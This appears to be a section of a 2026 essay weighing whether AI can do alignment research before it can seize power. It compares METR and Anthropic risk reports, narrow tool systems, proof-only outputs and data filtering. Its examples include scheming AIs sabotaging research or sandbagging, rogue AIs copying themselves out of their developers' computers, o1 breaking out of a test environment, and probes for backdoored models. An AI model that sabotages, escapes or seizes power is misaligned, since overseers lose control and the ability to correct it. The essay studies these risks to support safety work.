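Anthropic's view of this risk changed quickly in 2026. In February it rated the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development as very low. METR (2026) agreed in May that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, but only because of later evidence, such as METR's own tests. It found Anthropic's case inadequate because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, counted a missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

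In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading-edge projects lasting several weeks, but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. On a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. These weaknesses would be at least as serious in alignment research.

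According to an independent commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by August Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests to measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research and development were also becoming harder to measure.

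Anthropic now uses a threshold based on the speed of progress, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Under a company policy in force since July, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is plausibly the cause.

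Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the unpublished version of its assessment, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

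METR then published its own estimate on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

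The interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offered two explanations for this lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check METR's judgement. But METR did have unusual access. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees.

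Doubling the speed of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Suppose that a share s of progress used to come from growth in training compute and the rest from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve

(2 − s) / (1 − s)

times as fast for overall progress to double. That is 2.5 times if s is a third and 3 times if s is a half. Finding better algorithms also takes experiments, which need compute of their own. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour speeds up, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of these figures, or about 6 to 9 times. Cotra reasons in this way and arrives at roughly tenfold after allowing for the fact that the easiest discoveries get used up. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. Such self-reports are unreliable, and Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain.

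Anthropic's alignment researchers can use the same models. If their work depends more on labour and less on computing than capabilities research does, they could benefit more. Suppose labour speeds up tenfold in both fields. If labour and computing have equal weight in capabilities research, it goes √10, or about 3.2, times as fast. If labour has a weight of 0.8 in alignment research, it goes 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as fast. But this assumes that AI helps as much with alignment research as with the well-specified tasks METR measured, and the hardest parts of alignment research are not well specified.

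A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating the latter. The commenter reasoned that developers can ultimately judge capabilities research by objective results such as revenue or chip production, but must rely on fallible human judgement to evaluate alignment research. They can also try again after a failed attempt to make AI more capable, whereas a failure of alignment might be permanent. Carlsmith replied that this was very possible and that it made limits on AI progress extremely important.

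Anthropic first told investors, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November, a few days after METR's assessment, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The declaration does not mean that any existing model could develop a better successor by itself.

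### Is alignment research easier than every dangerous task?

The table lists these dates beside measured contributions to alignment research. The earliest contribution is from May 2023, when OpenAI had GPT-4 explain what each of about 300,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2 responds to. OpenAI scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Most explanations scored poorly, but just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

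| Date | Dangerous ability | Alignment research | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | | GPT-4 explains some of GPT-2's neurons | Automatic score |
| May 2025 | Anthropic can't rule out serious help with biological weapons | | Trial with novices, among other tests |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as "high" in biology | | Precaution, no definite evidence |
| September 2025 | Hackers use Claude for most of a spying campaign | | Real attacks |
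| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as "high" in hacking | | Tests that could not rule it out |
| April 2026 | Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview | Claude agents beat tuned methods for training a strong model with a weak one | Flaws found in real software; automatic score |
| August 2026 | OpenAI finds signs of "critical" hacking ability in Astra | Claude agents reduce ten known failures in small models | Preliminary tests; benchmarks |
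| November 2026 | Anthropic says it has met its threshold for AI development | | Expected rate of progress |
| Not yet | Seizing power | Matching top experts at all alignment research | |

Whether automated alignment research or dangerous abilities came first depends on how much of the research the AI has to do. If explaining a few neurons is enough, AI could do alignment research two years before it crossed the first danger threshold. But GPT-4 was nowhere near able to take over the work from people, so this is little help to OpenAI's plan. If the AI has to invent methods that beat those of human researchers, it could do so about a year after the first biological threshold was crossed. If it has to match top experts at everything, as Carlsmith requires of an alignment MVP, AI has already crossed several danger thresholds and still can't do alignment research at that level.

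These dates are biased, though, because companies declare a dangerous ability when they can't rule it out, but count a contribution to research only when somebody has demonstrated it. Suppose that AI gains two abilities at the same moment, and that a company's uncertainty about when each one arrives follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months. If the company declares the dangerous ability when there is a 10% chance that it has arrived, and the useful one when there is a 90% chance, the declarations will be about 15 months apart (2 × 1.28 × 6). That is also the time between Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 and the experiment on ten failures, so caution alone could explain the gap in the table.

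The biological threshold also concerns AI *helping* someone, whereas the Claude agents did most of the research themselves, so a fairer comparison would be with AI's help to human alignment researchers. By November 2025, managers at Anthropic valued that help at 10–25% of their staff, and it had presumably been useful for some time before then.

Even so, the strict ordering claim that alignment research is easier than every dangerous task is very probably false for any AI good enough to take over most of the research. One counterexample is enough to disprove it, and there are now two strong candidates. The spying campaign and the flaws found by Mythos Preview don't depend on cautious declarations. An AI also doesn't need to invent anything to guide a novice through existing knowledge, so it would be surprising if that were harder than leading a research programme.

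The failure of the strict claim weakens the plan less than it might seem. Biological weapons and most cyberattacks are dangers of misuse, which a developer can address by controlling who has access to a model. A company could let its own researchers use a model that it would never offer to the public. Access controls sometimes fail. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its screening for chemical and biological misuse for eleven months. If the worry is instead that an automated alignment researcher will turn against its developers, the dangerous task that matters most is seizing power.

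### Is it easier than seizing power?

This gives a weaker ordering claim. Writing S for seizing power from humans and A, as before, for alignment research, it is

c(A) < c(S).

The claim would still hold if AI could do every other dangerous task first. Carlsmith defends a similar claim, with A set at the level of top human experts. He expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct it, could also do alignment research at that level. He adds that such an AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. If it built a more capable successor without knowing how to give it the right goals, it could lose power to the successor as people had lost power to it.

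The first part of this is more a reasonable expectation than an argument. To take power from people who are trying to keep it, an AI would probably need to plan over long periods, predict what others will do, find weaknesses in complicated systems and recover from setbacks. A system that can do all this should be able to learn a young research field.

The point about successors is weaker because an AI would only have to solve alignment "eventually". It could seize power first and do the research afterwards, with far more computers than it had before. It could also run more copies of itself, which would already share its goals, or make human researchers do the work. Only an AI that needed a more capable successor in order to seize power would have to solve alignment beforehand.

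Another commenter on the essay thought that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would have a better chance of taking control than of doing alignment research. Stalin was exceptionally good at gaining power and had no known talent for computer science. Seizing power may also depend on numbers, speed and position as much as on ability. A million copies might together overpower people even if no single copy could, but a million mediocre researchers might never come up with an idea that alignment research requires.

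The same commenter argued that the restrictions people impose for safety would slow the AIs doing alignment research but not AIs that had escaped. Carlsmith answered that rogue AIs improving themselves would also have to take care to preserve their goals. He accepted that freedom from human restrictions would be an advantage, though the AIs would first have to copy themselves out of their developer's computers.

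Carlsmith also conceded that there may be a band of capability in which an AI can take over but cannot do top-level alignment research, provided that its takeover plan doesn't involve building more capable AI that it would have to align. If this band, c(S) ≤ capability < c(A), exists, the weaker ordering claim is false. Carlsmith did not consider this the central case, and neither he nor the commenter offered a way to estimate the band's width.

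Even without such a band, Carlsmith's expectation is not enough for developers, who need either some room between the two thresholds or an AI that does not want power. If every AI that can seize power can also do top-level alignment research, then c(A) ≤ c(S), but the two may be equal. In that case, the first AI able to do the research would also be able to seize power. Carlsmith points out that a scheming AI could sabotage its research or pretend to be worse at it than it is.

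### Safety that depends on weakness

No company has declared that a model can seize power, and nobody can test for that ability directly. The nearest substitutes are assessments of whether a model could do serious harm by acting against its developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, is a pilot assessment of the smaller risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI start operating outside human control.

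Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models' abilities were limited. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its *Risk Report* (2026) starts its argument with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably couldn't do much harm without being noticed.

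Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but asked for only minor changes.

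If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, Anthropic's July models were below c(S). Claude agents were already producing useful alignment research around that time, so AI could do some of this research before it could seize power. OpenAI hoped for this situation in 2022, in which a model too weak to cause a catastrophe helps align its successors. It supports the weaker ordering claim for the parts of alignment research that a computer can score.

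The July models probably could not seize power, and METR's tests of Mythos 5 suggest that they could not do top-level research either. Both thresholds therefore still lay ahead, and nobody has seen which comes first. An AI that is safe because it is weak becomes less safe with every improvement, including those that would make it a better researcher.

Faster progress shortens the time between the two abilities, whichever arrives first. Suppose, on the earlier scale, that top-level alignment research needs a capability of 110 and seizing power needs 120. At 20 points a year, developers would have six months with an AI that could do the research but could not seize power. At the doubled rate that METR estimates for Anthropic, they would have three months. If seizing power needed 110 and the research needed 120, doubling the rate would halve the period in which AI could seize power but not do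 the research, but it would also halve the time developers had to prepare for that period.

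## Whether narrower systems could do the work

Developers might be able to build an AI that is good at research but lacks something it would need to be dangerous, rather than rely on it being weak in general. OpenAI hoped to do this in 2022. Researchers have proposed leaving out long-term goals, the power to act, or particular kinds of knowledge, or limiting the system's output to formal proofs.

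### AI without goals of its own

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a large collection of AI services in place of a single general agent. A wiki entry on the Alignment Forum (Sotala, 2020) defines a service as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources and time. This definition rules out open-ended goals but not broad knowledge. Extremely good translation would count as a service, although it requires knowing a great deal about engineering, history and science.

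In alignment research, one service could suggest experiments, another could write the code, and others could run it and look for mistakes. None would need to plan beyond its own job. But one service would still have to understand the research programme well enough to choose the next experiment. Leike's plan to divide research into small tasks has the same difficulty.

Drexler expected the collection as a whole to be powerful. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he treats research and development as a set of tasks to automate, and predicts that automating them will lead to recursive improvement in technology. He wrote that "automated service development is general intelligence". The collection can therefore do at least one dangerous task, runaway AI development, and the protection comes from people deciding which services to run and how to connect them.

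Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, would leave out agency altogether. He and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would try to explain what it observes, without acting on the world or trying to please people. One part generates theories that could account for the data, and another answers questions by weighing the theories' predictions. People could use it to speed up research, including research on AI safety, or to check what an AI agent is about to do. For such a check, it would calculate

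P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) · P(harm | theory, action),

and block the action if the result is too high. Suppose a theory with a probability of 95% gives the action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and a rival theory with a probability of 5% gives it a 50% chance. The overall chance is about 2.6%, but a system that relied on the likelier theory alone would put it at 0.1%.

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to build a safer alternative to today's models. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported in July that LawZero had a formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that monitors other models and blocks them when necessary. Such a guardrail could be very useful, but it makes an agent safer to use and does not replace it, so someone would still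 have to build the system that does the research.

A Scientist AI would also contain dangerous knowledge. A criminal could ask it which attack on a computer system is most likely to succeed. Anyone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and having a simple program carry out each answer.

### Do tools stay tools?

The writer Gwern Branwen expects people to turn tool AIs into agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that agents are worth more to their users. For example, people want to arrive at their destination, and directions only help them get there. Human supervisors also slow a system down, and they contribute less as it improves. By about 2007, people who played chess in partnership with a computer were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes.

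His second argument is that agents are better at thinking as well as acting, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a model fails above some unknown setting between 1 and 1,000, and a researcher can run only ten tests. If she has to choose all ten in advance, the best she can do is space them evenly, which narrows the answer to about 90 settings. Choosing each test after seeing the last result lets her halve the range every time and find the exact setting.

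Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. He acknowledges that someone could accept this and still think the two are equally intelligent.

One possible answer, though less convincing now than a few years ago, is that language models get most of their intelligence from predicting a fixed body of text and comparatively little from training as agents. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI says it made the new model by giving Kimi K3 far more post-training, including trial-and-error learning in hundreds of fields, and reports gains in all of them. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?* argues that such training also makes models more driven, citing OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

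Drexler makes a more modest claim, quoted in *Comprehensive AI services*, that agents are one class of product "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress". He doesn't deny that people will build them. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he says that the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated". Even if Gwern is right about what the market will prefer, Drexler could still be right that a developer can do research without agents.

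How much doing without agents would slow research depends on how long the experiments take. The Claude agents that reduced ten known failures at Anthropic chose each method after seeing how the last one had scored, and they tried roughly 150 methods per failure. Having a person spend ten minutes approving each attempt would have taken 25 hours per failure. Since each training run took about half an hour, that delay would have been substantial but manageable. For experiments that take seconds, people would spend far longer approving them than the computer spent running them, and would be tempted to approve without reading. Competition matters less here than in Gwern's examples, because a company can use tools for its own alignment research while selling agents to everyone else. But it would still fall behind a rival whose researchers use agents for everything.

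### Systems that only produce proofs

The theorem prover that Leike described doesn't need goals in the world, and nobody has to trust it, because a simple program can check its proofs. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that such checks take almost no resources, whereas each test in biology is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

Developers can build such a system by training a narrow model or by restricting a general one. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which wrote its proofs in Lean, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. General models have since taken the lead, as with the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A general model restricted to outputting proofs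 keeps its other capabilities, so its safety depends on the restriction.

That restriction can be very tight. A long proof could hide a message, but researchers can have a computer check the proof, delete it unread, and keep only the fact that the theorem is true. A hundred questions would then give them a hundred yes-or-no answers, about as much information as a dozen characters of text. The researchers would lose any insight the proof contained, and the system could still withhold proofs it had found, but it would find it very hard to manipulate anyone.

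But few questions in alignment can be stated as theorems. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower limits on how accurately very small trained transformers pick the largest number in a list. That task has an exact definition and few possible inputs. With four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 17 million, so a computer could try them all. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts that are 100 fragments long, and nobody can write down in Lean what it means for its answers to be honest.

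Proofs can still help with the parts of the problem that people can define. They can show that security software meets its specification, which would make an AI easier to contain, and they can establish results in learning theory. But people have to choose the specification, and deciding whether it captures what they care about seems to need broad reasoning.

### Tools for reading a network

Some alignment tasks are narrow enough for a very simple system. A linear probe, for example, multiplies each number in one layer of a network by a weight and adds up the results. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on models they had trained to misbehave after a certain signal. The probes' scores almost perfectly separated the cases where a model was about to misbehave from the rest. Such a probe has a few thousand weights and cannot do anything dangerous. But it detects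 only one thing, and the researchers warned that misbehaviour they had trained in might be easier to detect than misbehaviour that arises by itself.

A tool that translates a network's internal activity into text can answer many more questions. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 explain individual neurons. The following year, Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt trained a model to translate internal activity more directly. They gave one language model an instruction, such as to adopt a persona, and recorded its internal activity. They then trained a second model to answer questions about the instruction from that activity alone.

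This is useful because a model's internal activity may contain information that its answers hide. But the translator may give a plausible guess instead of a faithful reading, and researchers can check it only when they already know the truth. Although the translator's job is narrow, it has roughly the same abilities as the model it examines. Pan and colleagues' second model was a copy of the first, since a system needs the concepts of personas, lies and plans to describe them.

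### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Another approach is to keep a general model but train it without the material it would need for a dangerous task. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biology that has both peaceful and military uses. The models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and their general abilities did not suffer. The gap in their knowledge persisted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. However, the models could still use such information if it was supplied in the prompt.

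Other attempts to filter training data have been less successful. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's accuracy on related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would get 25%, so the model lost only a third of its advantage over guessing. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data for their specialised DNA model. Another group then recovered some of the missing ability with further training, although the result was not very accurate. A narrow system like Evo 2 can also be dangerous if its field is dangerous.

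Moonshot tried to remove its model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company noticed this skill improving steadily as post-training increased, and traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the trial-and-error stage. Before releasing the weights, which are now public and cannot be withdrawn, Moonshot removed both but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

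The company's test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security material | 90.5% |
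| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models can do. By its own count it succeeded, since the released model scores below DeepSeek's. Government testers in Britain and the United States had found K3 well behind the leading American models. In results published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

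Filtering might work better on facts than on hacking. A model that has never read an obscure laboratory finding can't easily deduce it, because the finding depends on how nature is. An exploit depends mostly on the program in front of the model. Finding one means reading code closely, working out what happens in memory, and testing guesses. Programmers do all of this when they fix ordinary bugs, so a model that practises debugging also practises most of the skills needed for hacking.

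Hacking also gives quick feedback, so a model can make up for lost knowledge by trying again. Moonshot counted a task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts, but a real attacker could make many more. If the attempts were independent, scores of 90.5% and 81% would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 54% and 43%.

But these studies don't isolate the difference between facts and skills. *Deep Ignorance* filtered the data before training small models from scratch, while Moonshot started from a model with nearly three trillion parameters, which had presumably already learned a lot about security. The biology models had to answer questions, and Moonshot's model had to produce working attacks. A fair comparison would train two large models from scratch, one without the biology material and one without the security material, and test both on practical tasks. Filtering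 might also become less effective for biology as models get better at reasoning from the remaining data.

Choosing what to leave out of an AI research assistant for alignment is difficult because some of the knowledge it needs is also dangerous. It could probably do without most of virology, and removing that would reduce one danger while barely affecting its usefulness. But it would need to know programming, which includes much of what hacking requires, and how to train and test AI systems, which runaway AI development also requires.

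### Specialised and general models in protein design

The best examples of narrow systems that do valuable research come from science. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins but can't do unrelated tasks such as writing an email, earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. RFdiffusion, released in 2023, designs new proteins. OpenAI built a specialised model, GPT-4b micro, by training a small general model further on protein data.

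General models are now competing with these systems. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In one example, a model proposed how a new protein might fit against its target, then wrote a program to search for suitable shapes (凤凰网, *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, 2026). Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences for these designs and picked which ones to test. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets.

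RFdiffusion's developers had reported 19%. The comparison is loose because the two groups shared only three of their five targets, and success varies greatly between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that 18 of the 35 successes were on one target and only one was on another. It also lists results from computer benchmarks, where the general models did better:

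| Task | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed part | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting a small molecule to a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The score of 43.7% came from an unreleased research model, and GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion on the same task. The general models may also have memorised some of the benchmark answers. They were poor at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which is what AlphaFold does.

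Narrow systems remain competitive in protein design, and a laboratory that wants a protein-design system that can't hack can still use one. But the commercial reason for building them is weakening, because a company that already has a general model can get much of the same ability from it without a separate project. General models can also operate the narrow ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that an earlier OpenAI model excelled at running protein-design software and at reproducing published biological AI tools.

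Alignment research is a less promising field for a narrow system. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out over half a century, each a correct answer to the same kind of question. Nobody has a comparable archive of solved alignment problems. A model could specialise in a well-measured part of the field, such as detecting one kind of deception, but the rest of the research would have to draw on what general models learn from ordinary text.

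### One model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic says they are the same underlying model, although they look like a narrower system and a broader one. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in these fields can apply to use Mythos.

The limit is therefore on what users can get from the model, not on what it can do. Such safeguards can hide considerable ability. With OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol beat every model SecureBio had tested before on three of four tests of biological knowledge.

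In the earlier example, a catastrophic cyberattack needs a hacking score of 70. A narrow system that scores 40 will fail however often someone asks. Suppose a general system scores 90 and has a filter that stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts. If someone made 10,000 independent attempts, at least one would almost certainly get through. In practice, the company might notice and close the account, but anyone who stole the model's weights could run it without the filter. Anyone can download the weights of an open model like Kimi, which is why Moonshot tried to remove the skill itself.

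A developer can lift safeguards for people it trusts, which is an advantage over narrowness. A hospital's security team can use Mythos to find flaws before criminals do, whereas a model that had never learned this skill couldn't help them. But restricting who can use a model does little if the model turns against its developer, since it would still be able to hack.
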